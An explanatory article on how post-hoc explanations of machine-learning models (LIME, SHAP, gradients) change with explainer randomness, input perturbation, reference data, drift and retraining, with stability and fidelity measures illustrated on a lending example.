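# Stable and faithful explanations of machine-learning models when data and models change

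## What an explanation is and why it changes

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output that a separate procedure, called an explainer, produces after training. Neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees combine their inputs in ways that nobody can read off the stored parameters. The explainer therefore probes the trained model and returns a short summary, usually a ranked list of the inputs that mattered most.

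A lender refuses someone a personal loan because its model gave the application too high a risk score. When the applicant asks why, the lender runs an explainer, which attributes 1.2 points of the score to the applicant's debt and 0.4 points to missed payments. This kind of explanation is called a feature attribution, and it gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. Feature importance measures how much the model relies on a feature across many cases.

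The applicant may spend months acting on the answer, and the model can change in that time. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) describes a lender that names low salary as the main reason for a refusal. While the applicant tries to earn more, the lender retrains the model, which now depends mainly on credit score, so the higher salary helps less than the explanation implied.

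Fidelity, which some papers call faithfulness, is how well an explanation matches what the model does. Stability is how little an explanation changes across repeated runs, similar inputs, time or retrained models, and the term is unclear unless one specifies which of these is meant. Meyer and colleagues reserve "stability" for changing models and use "robustness" when the model is fixed, but they note that the literature is inconsistent about this.

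### Three explainers

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), approximates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It makes many altered copies of the application by switching off random subsets of its features, and runs the lender's model $f$ on each copy $z$. Each copy gets a weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the application $x$ and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. LIME then fits a linear function $g$, with only a few non-zero coefficients, that keeps the weighted error $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$ small, where $z'$ records which features stayed on. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation where the model is highly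 non-linear even close to the applicant. They suggest estimating the quality of the fit on the sampled copies and showing it to the user.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It divides a model's output among the features by a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a payoff among players. The rule needs to know what the model would return if some features were absent, and most models cannot run with blanks. In the common version the explainer fills the blanks with values from a reference sample, also called background data, and averages the results. If $S$ is the set of features that keep the applicant's values, this average is $v(S) = \mathbb{E}_Z[f(x_S, Z_{\text{rest}})]$, with $Z$ a row of the reference sample. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is the average rise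 in $v$ when $i$ joins a set of other features:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The values have a property called local accuracy: added to a base value, the model's average output over the reference sample, they equal the model's output for this applicant. The sum has $2^{d-1}$ terms for each feature, so general-purpose estimators such as Kernel SHAP evaluate only a random selection of sets when $d$ is large.

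Input gradients explain a prediction without altered copies of the case or a reference sample. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) uses the gradient of the model's class probability at the case as the explanation. For each feature, the gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when only that feature moves by a tiny amount. Its sign gives the direction of the effect and its absolute value the strength. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applies the idea to image classifiers, where a single backward pass through the network yields the derivative for every pixel. However, a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a case. Where the output is nearly flat, the gradient is close to zero, even for a feature whose large value put the applicant on the flat part.

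### Drift

The data used to train a lender's model can become outdated. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, define drift as a change in the distribution that generates the data. Let $X$ be the features and $Y$ the outcome, here whether the borrower repays. The joint distribution factors as $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$, and either factor can change. Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed. For example, applicants may have more debt than before, while a given level of debt still carries the same risk. Concept drift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. For example, interest rates may rise, so that the same debt leads to default more often. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, add label shift, a change in the overall share of each outcome, and observe that these forms of drift rarely occur alone.

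The terms for drift are used inconsistently. Covariate shift is also called "virtual drift" or "data drift", and concept drift is also called "real drift". *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution and cites a growing number of publications that do the same. Hinder and colleagues also describe a classification of drift by timing. Drift can be abrupt, incremental (the distribution moves smoothly from old to new), or gradual (samples come sometimes from the old distribution and sometimes from the new one). It can also recur, for instance with the seasons.

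Neither covariate shift nor concept drift changes a stored model. If the lender keeps the same model and reference sample, this applicant's explanation stays the same, apart from random variation, however much the population has changed. Drift affects an explanation when the lender refreshes the reference sample or retrains the model. Covariate shift alone can change explanations through retraining. Haug, Braun and colleagues (2022), in *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams*, updated a logistic regression on synthetic data batch by batch. Covariate shift moved the learned decision boundary, and the average SHAP attribution with it, although the best possible boundary had not moved.

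### Four sources of change

The same applicant, or two very similar ones, can get different explanations because of random draws inside the explainer, a slightly different input, a different reference sample or a different model.

Random draws are the simplest case of noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists LIME's sampling around the input as a source of uncertainty in its explanations. SHAP estimators often draw both sets of features and a small reference sample. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a refused applicant from a German credit dataset. One run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while a rerun on the same model and application ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest. They also ran Kernel SHAP five times per case, each time with a new reference sample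 of 100 rows. For a neural network on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of borrowers, the most important feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On two much smaller datasets, the same feature ranked first in about 96 to 97% of runs, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the data.

Nobody should have to interpret this kind of change, because nothing about the applicant, the model or the population causes it. More computation reduces it. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that SHAP values and rankings were steadier with larger reference samples, and attributes this partly to sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

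An explanation that changes when the input changes slightly is harder to judge. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, found several popular explanation methods unstable under very small changes to the input. Whether this instability is a fault depends on the model. A decision tree that splits at a debt ratio of 40% does treat applicants at 39.9% and 40.1% differently, and a faithful explanation has to show that difference. If a model behaves the same way around both applicants, a large change in the attributions comes from the explanation method and is noise.

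Drawing the reference sample from a different population changes the question that an explanation answers. *Do not explain without context* (Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues, 2021) explains one prediction for one borrower from the Give Me Some Credit data against three reference samples. Compared with all applicants, or with those who had repaid, monthly income was the most important feature. Compared with those who had defaulted, income ranked below the number of payments more than 90 days late and the use of revolving credit, and the attribution for revolving credit changed sign. All three explanations are correct. The first roughly answers "why does this person differ from the average applicant?" and the third "why does this person differ from other defaulters?". A user should see such a change only together with the name of the comparison group, which distinguishes it from the noise produced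 by drawing another 100 rows from the same population.

Users most need to know when the model has changed, because the old explanation describes a model that is no longer in use. Haug and colleagues use local accuracy to show that if the output for an applicant changes, the base value or at least one attribution must change too. But two attributions can also change in opposite directions and leave the output unchanged, so monitoring only the scores will miss some changes in the explanation. Recomputing every past explanation after each update often takes too much computation, which is one reason to use estimators that update incrementally.

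Retraining can change a model even when the data stay the same. Hwang and colleagues also retrained models on the same data, changing only the random seed. This generally changed explanations more than the explainer's own randomness did on the smaller datasets, and less on the larger ones. A change in a model's reasons caused by a new seed is arbitrary, but hiding it would misdescribe the model in use, so it should be prevented during training.

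Tracing a change to its source also helps whoever maintains the model decide how to respond. *What Changed?* (2026) recommends retraining after concept drift. After covariate shift, it recommends reweighting the data or collecting more, because retraining in that case wastes labels and can make the model's probabilities less accurate.

### A linear example

With a linear model the effects are easy to compute by hand. Let $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$ and treat the features as independent. Adding feature $j$ to any set replaces its average contribution, $w_j$ times the mean, with its actual one, $w_j x_j$. The difference is the same for every set, so the SHAP value is

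$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \text{mean}_j)$$

as Lundberg and Lee state. The base value is $b + \sum_j w_j\,\text{mean}_j$. (Their paper prints plain $b$, which fits local accuracy when the features have mean zero.)

Say the lender's model has two features, debt and missed payments, with weights 0.6 and 0.4 and $b = 0$. The applicant's values are 2 and 1.

| Situation | Weights | Means | Base value | Attributions (debt, missed payments) | Score |
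|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original decision | (0.6, 0.4) | (0, 0) | 0 | (1.2, 0.4) | 1.6 |
| Average debt has risen | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.4) | 1.6 |
| Model retrained | (0.3, 0.7) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0.6, 0.7) | 1.3 |

When average debt rises by one unit and the lender refreshes the reference sample, the attribution for debt halves. The person, model and score are unchanged, but the applicant's debt is now closer to the average, and the missing 0.6 has moved into the base value. Retraining also lowers the debt attribution to 0.6, but in that case the model has changed and missed payments have become the leading reason. A user who saw only the debt attribution could not tell the two cases apart. The input gradient differs between them because it equals the weights, which stay at (0.6, 0.4) when the mean moves and become (0.3, 0.7) on retraining. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*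 (2021) shows the same dependence on the reference sample with a model that adds up its inputs. The model's SHAP values change drastically when the background switches from a row of zeros to 100 random points between 0 and 10. By the formula, each value should fall by about five.

The same arithmetic shows the effect of random draws. Suppose both features have a standard deviation of one and the explainer estimates their means from 100 random rows. Each estimated mean has a standard error of 0.1, so the original debt attribution of 1.2 varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.06. Variation caused only by the random draw is called the noise floor. In the original decision the two attributions are 0.8 apart, so the noise is harmless. After retraining they are only 0.1 apart, and if the features are independent, about one run in ten will rank them in the wrong order.

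### Stable and false

Stability alone is easy to achieve. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes an explainer that gives each of $P$ features the value $1/P$ for every model. Its output stays the same through reruns, drift and retraining, but contains no information about the model. At the opposite extreme, an explanation follows every fluctuation and presents noise as information about the model. The central difficulty in keeping explanations usable over time is to suppress noise without also suppressing real changes.

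Some widely used methods give explanations that stay the same even when the model changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took trained image classifiers and replaced their learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from Guided BackProp, a variant that discards negative gradient values as it passes them back through the network, stayed the same even as the model lost everything it had learned. The Guided BackProp maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

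A milder version occurs in SHAP. When cluster centres replace the random reference rows, repeated runs agree closely with each other but can still differ from explanations computed from the full training data. Hwang and colleagues measured this difference for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit. The three leading features differed by more than the study's benchmark for random reshuffling in 89% of comparisons with cluster centres, against 6% with ordinary random rows. They caution that the gap is not purely error, because a compressed reference sample defines a different quantity.

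Better engineering cannot remove all of the conflict between stability and faithfulness. Suppose the application form records two nearly identical features, such as annual salary and monthly pay. Each retrained model will rely more on one or the other, largely by chance. A ranking that always puts salary first is stable, but *The Attribution Impossibility* shows that for fully interchangeable features it agrees with the model's own attributions at most half the time. A ranking that follows the model can flip each time the model is retrained. The remaining option is to leave the two features unranked and tell the applicant only that income counted.

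## Measuring stability and fidelity

A good stability score is weak evidence of fidelity, and vice versa, so a test needs to measure both. In the formulas below, $\phi(x)$ is the list of attributions for a case $x$, with one number for each of its $d$ features.

### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, search the neighbourhood of a case for the input whose explanation differs most in proportion to its distance:

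$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

This is the local Lipschitz estimate, and a high value means an unstable explanation. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, they take the maximum over real test cases within $\epsilon$ of $x$. In one of their examples, an image classifier gave the same breed a probability of 0.7308 for a photograph of a dog and 0.7307 for a nearly identical copy, yet the two gradient maps looked very different.

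The estimate is hard to interpret on its own, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal. A limited search can only underestimate the true maximum. Their search allowed 40 evaluations for LIME and SHAP and 200 for faster explainers, so LIME and SHAP faced an easier test. Doubling every attribution also doubles the estimate. *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) reports average values of 0.16 for LIME and 1.76 for SHAP on heart-disease data, but 1.65 and 1.97 on thyroid-cancer data. The two explainers' values can be compared only if their attributions are on the same scale.

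Randomness in an explainer can also inflate the ratio of explanation change to input change. In the linear lending example, the debt attribution varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.06. If two runs differ by that much and their inputs are 0.001 apart, the ratio is 60, even though the input change did not cause the difference.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drop the division and call the result max-sensitivity:

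$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|$$

Suppose an explanation jumps by 0.5 where a decision tree splits. Two inputs on either side of the split give a Lipschitz ratio of 50 if they are 0.01 apart and 5,000 if they are 0.0001 apart, while max-sensitivity is 0.5 in both cases. Gradients of many neural networks jump in the same way. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the attributions do, but it depends on the radius $r$, so a score can't be interpreted without its radius.

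Both measures count every change in the explanation as a fault, even when the model itself behaves differently at the two inputs. Agarwal and colleagues raise this objection to the Lipschitz estimate and propose three measures of relative stability. All three have the form

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\,(\phi(x)-\phi(x'))/\phi(x)\,\right\|}{\max(\Delta(x,x'),\,\epsilon_{\min})}$$

where the division in the numerator is feature by feature, $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. In relative input stability, $\Delta$ is the percentage change in the input. In relative representation stability, it is the percentage change in the network's internal activations, which requires access to them. Relative output stability uses the change in the model's raw output scores. In all three, higher values mean less stability.

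Percentage changes make explainers with different scales comparable, but they exaggerate changes in small attributions. A rise from 0.01 to 0.03 is a 200% change, while a rise from 1.2 to 1.3 is about 8%. An attribution of exactly zero, which is common in LIME's short explanations, makes the percentage undefined unless the software adds a correction.

Relative output stability can also penalise a correct explanation. The lender's linear model gives debt a weight of 0.6 and missed payments a weight of 0.4. For an applicant with values of 2 and 1, raising debt by 0.2 and lowering missed payments by 0.3 leaves the score at 1.6. The SHAP values correctly move from (1.2, 0.4) to (1.32, 0.28), and the vector of relative changes has length of about 0.32. With $\epsilon_{\min} = 0.001$, the measure returns about 316, which looks like severe instability.

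Agarwal and colleagues tested seven explanation methods on 100 test cases per dataset, with 50 altered copies of each case, and included randomly assigned attributions as a control. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) addresses the same objection by comparing explanations only on inputs that the model treats as similar.

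### Comparing two attributions

Comparing two runs, or this month's explanation with last month's, involves no distance between inputs. There are just two attribution vectors, $a$ and $b$. Their cosine similarity is $a \cdot b / (\|a\|\,\|b\|)$, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of features:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{d(d-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{sign}(a_i-a_j)\,\text{sign}(b_i-b_j)$$

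Rank correlation runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked features that two explanations have in common.

Suppose one run returns (0.30, 0.28, 0.27, 0.10, 0.05) and the next returns (0.27, 0.28, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05). Their dot product is 0.2529 and each has a squared length of 0.2538, so the cosine is 0.996. Of the ten pairs of features, the three pairs among the top three features reverse their order and the other seven keep it, so $\tau = (7-3)/10 = 0.4$. The most important feature in one run is the third most important in the other. The table adds a third vector that keeps the original ranking but puts most of the weight on one feature.

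| Compared with (0.30, 0.28, 0.27, 0.10, 0.05) | (0.27, 0.28, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05) | (0.80, 0.10, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.996 | 0.71 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.4 | 1 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 1 |

Neither the cosine nor the rank measures are enough on their own. An applicant told only the main reason for a refusal would get a different answer in the second run, which the cosine does not reflect. The rank measures miss the change in the last column, where the leading reason has gone from one of three similar factors to nearly the whole explanation.

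Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, prove that a higher cosine goes with a higher tau only on average, under assumptions that include non-negative attributions. This does not rule out individual pairs like the one above. They also show three altered images whose attributions are at the same total absolute distance from those of the original image but have very different values of tau.

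Cosine similarity ignores overall size, so it does not change if every attribution grows tenfold. Rankings often use absolute values, so a feature can switch from raising the risk score to lowering it without changing its rank. Tau weighs all pairs equally. With 83 features there are 3,403 pairs, and only three of them concern the order of the top three, so reshuffling among irrelevant features can dominate the result. Definitions of tau also vary. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes Kendall's correlation as the proportion of pairs in the same order, which would give 0.7 instead of 0.4 for the two runs above.

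### Training randomness and explainer randomness

Hwang and colleagues applied several of these measures to repeated SHAP runs. They used one random seed to train the model and another to draw the reference sample, and changed one while keeping the other fixed. Five runs per case gave ten pairs to compare.

The separation is incomplete because the explainer seed does not control which feature sets Kernel SHAP evaluates. This matters mainly for German Credit, whose 16 features form 65,536 possible sets, of which the budget covers only 1,024. For datasets with ten features or fewer, the budget covers every set.

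A raw distance between two runs does not show whether the disagreement is large, so Hwang and colleagues compare it with randomly generated disagreement. For magnitudes, they spread a fixed total attribution $T$ over the features at random, using a Dirichlet distribution that favours a leading group. If that group has $r$ of the $d$ features and receives a share $\rho$ of the total on average, two independent draws $X$ and $Y$ satisfy

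$$\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^2 = 2T^2\,\frac{1-c}{1+\kappa}$$

where $c$ is the sum of the squares of the features' average shares: $\rho/r$ for each feature in the leading group and $(1-\rho)/(d-r)$ for each of the others. A higher $\kappa$ makes the draws more alike. The square root of the whole expression is the reference distance. For rankings, they use a Mallows model, which shuffles a common ranking and gives each result a probability proportional to $q^m$, where $m$ is the number of reversed pairs and $q$ is below 1. They vary the parameters and count how many pairs of runs exceed the lowest reference value.

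The share of pairs above the reference rounded to 0% on every dataset and model when measured by Euclidean distance. But when measured by the top three features, 10 to 65% of pairs on Give Me Some Credit exceeded the reference, depending on the model and on which of three sampling methods was used to draw the reference rows. Hwang and colleagues conclude that measures of magnitude can hide changes in rank. Rankings were unstable even when the model was confident, with predictions above 90% or below 10%.

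The contrast between 0% and 65% arises partly because the two percentages are based on very different thresholds. With $T = 0.4$, ten features and the study's parameters, the formula gives a lowest reference distance of about 0.125. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations from random reference samples lay on average only 0.006 to 0.010 from those computed with the full training data, so a typical run could not come near this threshold. The top-three threshold is so low that replacing a single feature exceeds it. For the neural network on this dataset, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of pairs, which is better evidence because that count needs no threshold.

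The refused applicant from German Credit, whose top three reasons changed completely between two runs, is an extreme case. The model gave this applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, yet no feature reached the top three in at least four of the five runs. For the median applicant in the same data, three features did. The refused applicant's attribution for existing credit lines ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from 2nd to 11th. Reporting how often each feature reaches the top three, as Hwang and colleagues do, shows readers this difference in stability between applicants. Some disagreement remained even with reference samples of 1,600 rows.

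### Fidelity

An explainer that returns (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for every case and every model scores perfectly on all the stability measures above. Since $\phi(x) - \phi(x')$ is always zero, the Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity and relative stability are zero as well. Any two of its explanations have a cosine, a tau and a top-k overlap of 1. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that such a constant minimises max-sensitivity, and they pair that measure with one called infidelity:

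$$\text{INFD}(x) = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^\top\phi(x) - \bigl(f(x)-f(x-I)\bigr)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input. The first term is the change in output that the explanation predicts, and the second is the actual change. Lower values are better. Attributions in this formula are rates per unit of input, like gradients, so each SHAP value first has to be divided by its feature's distance from the reference value.

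In the lender's linear model with weights (0.6, 0.4), suppose the perturbation $I$ lowers one randomly chosen feature by one unit. The explanation (0.6, 0.4) then has an infidelity of zero, and a constant explanation (0.5, 0.5), which contains no information about the model, has an infidelity of 0.01. When the lender retrains the model and the weights become (0.3, 0.7), the infidelity of the old explanation rises from zero to 0.09, making it less faithful than the constant, whose infidelity rises to 0.04.

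Infidelity depends on the perturbation $I$, so the choice of $I$ partly determines which explainer scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient has the lowest possible infidelity when $I$ makes tiny changes to single features, and that SHAP values do when the changes are drawn according to Shapley's weights. In their experiments, moderate smoothing often reduced sensitivity and improved fidelity at the same time.

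In a further check of the measure against human judgement, sixteen people looked at explanations of image classifiers that relied either on a picture or on its caption, and tried to tell which. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity, compared with 47 to 53% with three gradient-based methods. But the perturbations in this test removed exactly the left half of the image, which held the picture, or the right half, which held the caption. The result therefore supports infidelity as a measure when the tester already knows which features belong together.

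Deletion tests need only a ranking. The tester replaces the $k$ highest-ranked features with reference values and records how far the output moves. That number means little by itself, because removing any $k$ features may move the output, so the tester also removes random sets of the same size. With $T_k$ for the top $k$ features and $R$ for a random set of $k$, the quantity of interest is the gap:

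$$G_k = |f(x)-f(x_{\setminus T_k})| - \mathbb{E}_R\,|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R})|$$

A positive gap means that the ranking finds influential features better than chance. An insertion test instead starts from reference values and restores the top features first.

Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, ran both tests on a neural network that forecasts grocery sales, using 30 series chosen at random from 174,685. On average, the explainer's ranking beat a random order by 0.217 in the deletion test and 0.271 in the insertion test. Both averages are very unlikely to be due to chance, and the result held for five different draws of the reference sample. The gap varied widely between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion, so a good average does not show that the explanation of any one forecast is faithful. If the gaps are roughly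 normally distributed, a random order beat the explainer on about a quarter of the series in the insertion test.

Deletion tests can also underrate a feature when another feature duplicates its information. Suppose a lender's risk score is 0.6 if either annual salary or monthly pay is low, plus 0.3 if the applicant has missed payments. An applicant who meets all three conditions scores 0.9. One explanation of this score names only salary, and another names only missed payments. A comprehensiveness test deletes the named feature and measures how far the score falls. Deleting salary changes nothing, because low monthly pay still adds the 0.6, while deleting missed payments lowers the score by 0.3, so the test rates the missed-payments explanation higher. A sufficiency test instead keeps only the named feature. Salary alone preserves 0.6 and missed payments alone 0.3, so this test rates the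 salary explanation higher.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from the others. The paper does not treat this as measurement error. "The decision depended on salary" and "salary was enough for the decision" are different claims, and a tester has to decide which one the explanation makes. The tester also has to choose the reference values for a deletion test carefully. US rules require lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, and the official guidance offers two example methods, which compare the applicant with either the average of those who just passed or the average of all applicants. The reference values should match the comparison that the notice to the applicant implies.

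Replacing features one at a time can also create applicants who could not exist, such as one with a high salary and low monthly pay. The model's output for them may be weak evidence of how it treats real people.

### A flat fidelity score

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited SHAP and LIME on models that predict chronic malnutrition in the regions of Madagascar. The dataset has 253 records and 83 features, and the audit covered 30 test cases. They replaced the top $k$ features with their means and computed

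$$F_k = 1 - \frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus T_k})|}{|f(x)|+\epsilon}$$

For XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, the average score with SHAP was 0.620 whether 3, 5, 10, 41 or 82 features were removed. With LIME, it went from 0.622 to 0.620. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to the model's overconfidence. They argue that when a model's outputs are always close to 0 or 1, removing features shifts the output by a roughly constant fraction, so the test no longer separates good explanations from bad ones.

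$F_k$ is 1 when removing the "important" features leaves the output unchanged, so a high score means that those features made little difference. The paper interprets high scores the opposite way. For its neural network, LIME's top three features scored 0.984, which the paper takes as proof of their importance, although removing them changed the output by less than 2% on average. Removing SHAP's top three changed it by 16%. Yet the paper's overall Trust Score, which weights stability and $F$ equally, is higher for LIME than for SHAP on this network.

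A value of 0.62 means that the output changed by 38% on average. Removing the first three features produced all of this change, and removing 79 more added nothing. XGBoost may have relied on very few features that both explainers identified, in which case the flat line indicates good explanations. But if removing almost any three features would have had the same effect, the rankings are uninformative. The average could also hide differences between cases, for instance if the output changed completely in 38% of them and not at all in the rest.

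The audit lacks a random-feature control, which would separate the first two possibilities. If removing three random features left the score near 1, that would suggest the explainers had picked features that matter to the model, whereas a score of 0.62 would mean their choices were no better than random. The score at 82 features can't settle this, because removing that many features turns nearly every input into the same average record. SHAP and LIME agree there to within 0.001 for all six models in the audit, so that score depends on the model rather than the explanation.

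The audit's stability score for SHAP on XGBoost, 0.978 out of 1, has a different weakness. SHAP returned only zeros for some cases, and the auditors added a tiny constant to every attribution to make normalisation possible. This turns an all-zero explanation into one that gives all 83 features equal importance. Any two such explanations match perfectly, so they raised the score in the same way a constant explainer would.

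*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) addresses a similar ambiguity in language models, where a fidelity score near zero may mean that the explanation is bad or that the test cannot detect a good one. To resolve this, the paper runs the test on cases with a known answer. It takes sentences with exactly one positive or negative word, deletes that word, and checks whether the test registers the change. For tabular data, one could train XGBoost on artificial records whose outcome depends on three chosen features, then compare the test's scores for the correct feature ranking and a random one.

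### A test protocol

The order of the tests matters, because each one supplies the yardstick for the next.

1. **Repeat runs.** Keep the model, the case and the reference population fixed, and run the explainer at least five times with new random draws. Record a magnitude measure, a rank measure and how often the leading feature changes. The spread is the noise floor. Run a deletion test on each explanation, with random features as a control, to see whether the runs that disagree are equally faithful.

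2. **Perturb inputs.** Make small, realistic changes to the case and record how far both the explanation and the model's output move. Gaussian noise is only one option: *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes tests of SHAP that shuffle values or insert medians. Only changes above the noise floor count. Where the explanation moves and the output does not, compute infidelity at both inputs before calling it unstable, since two effects may have cancelled out.

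3. **Compare periods.** Explain the same fixed set of cases with the old and the new system. Replace the reference sample first and the model second, so that the effects stay separate. Retrain a few times on the old data with different seeds as well, to find out how much explanations change through training randomness alone. Then compute the infidelity of the old explanations on the new model, which shows whether they still describe it.

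At every step, evaluators should run the same tests on a constant explanation and a random ranking. A procedure that does not distinguish these baselines from the real explainer is not measuring fidelity.

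## Reducing the randomness of the explainer

When an explainer gives two different explanations for the same applicant and the same model, the difference comes from its random draws. LIME draws altered copies of the application, while Kernel SHAP draws sets of features and often the reference rows. Drawing more samples reduces the variation, and some methods avoid random draws, but several of these remedies also change what the explanation describes.

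### Why two runs differ

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, point out that the model itself labels LIME's altered copies, so the labels contain no noise. If the model were linear around the applicant, ordinary least squares would recover the same coefficients from any large enough set of copies. Real models curve and jump, so a straight line misses most of the copies. With too few copies, the line fits the peculiarities of the sample, and a new sample gives a different line.

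Sometimes only a small fraction of the copies drawn have much effect on the fit. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows this for images, where LIME switches off regions of the picture. With 20 regions, a typical copy loses ten and gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$ at LIME's default kernel width of 0.25. A copy that loses a single region still gets only about $10^{-7}$, and two copies in 100,000 lose one region or none. LIME also applies a penalty that pulls all coefficients towards zero, and with such small weights the penalty dominates the fit. The ranking of regions then depends on tiny differences between coefficients near zero.

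Tan and colleagues ran LIME repeatedly on each of 100 photographs, using over 2,000 altered copies of the photograph per run, and compared the top 20 regions from different runs. The average Jaccard index (the number of regions in both lists divided by the number in either list) was about 0.4, which means that two runs shared only about 11 of their 20 regions.

Kernel SHAP also fits a regression, whose data points are the sets of features it samples. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, ran it 250 times on one prediction from a census income dataset and found that nearly all of the error was variance rather than bias. They prove that the variance of a modified version of the estimator falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples, so four times as many samples halve the typical error. Their experiments suggest the same rate for the original.

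Fixing the random seed makes every rerun return the same list, but it hides the variance without reducing it. The list is still one random draw, no closer to the long-run average. An auditor who uses a different seed may get a different main reason for the refusal, and a lender could try several seeds and keep the answer it prefers. A fixed seed does help when comparing two models, because the same draws affect both explanations and part of the noise cancels.

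### How many samples are enough

Suppose an explainer estimates attributions of 0.12 for debt and 0.10 for missed payments. Each estimate is an average over $n$ samples with a standard deviation of 0.5 per sample, and the errors are independent. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{n}+\frac{0.5^2}{n}} \approx \frac{0.71}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The gap of 0.02 equals two standard errors at $n = 5{,}000$. If these are the true values, about 2% of runs with that many samples rank the two features in the wrong order, compared with about 19% of runs with 1,000 samples. A gap of 0.01 would need 20,000 samples for the same 2% error rate. Kernel SHAP with 100 reference rows evaluates the model 100 times for each sampled set, so 5,000 sets take 500,000 evaluations.

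Nobody knows the gap in advance. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, therefore let the explainer test during the run whether it has drawn enough. LIME often picks its features one at a time, adding the one most correlated with the part of the output that the previous choices leave unexplained. At each step, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates, with correlations $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$, and accepts the leader only if

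$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\hat s^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat s^2$ is the estimated variance of the difference per sample and $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The factor of 2 is there because a repeat run has its own sampling error on top of the error in the current run. In the lending example, the same factor would raise the requirement for two standard errors from 5,000 samples to 10,000. If the test fails, S-LIME calculates how many samples would be enough and starts again. A lead half as large as necessary calls for four times as many.

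The table shows the average Jaccard index over 20 repeats for explanations of a random forest's prediction for one breast-cancer case and a recurrent neural network's sepsis prediction for one intensive-care patient.

| Number of top features | Breast cancer, LIME | Breast cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
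| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

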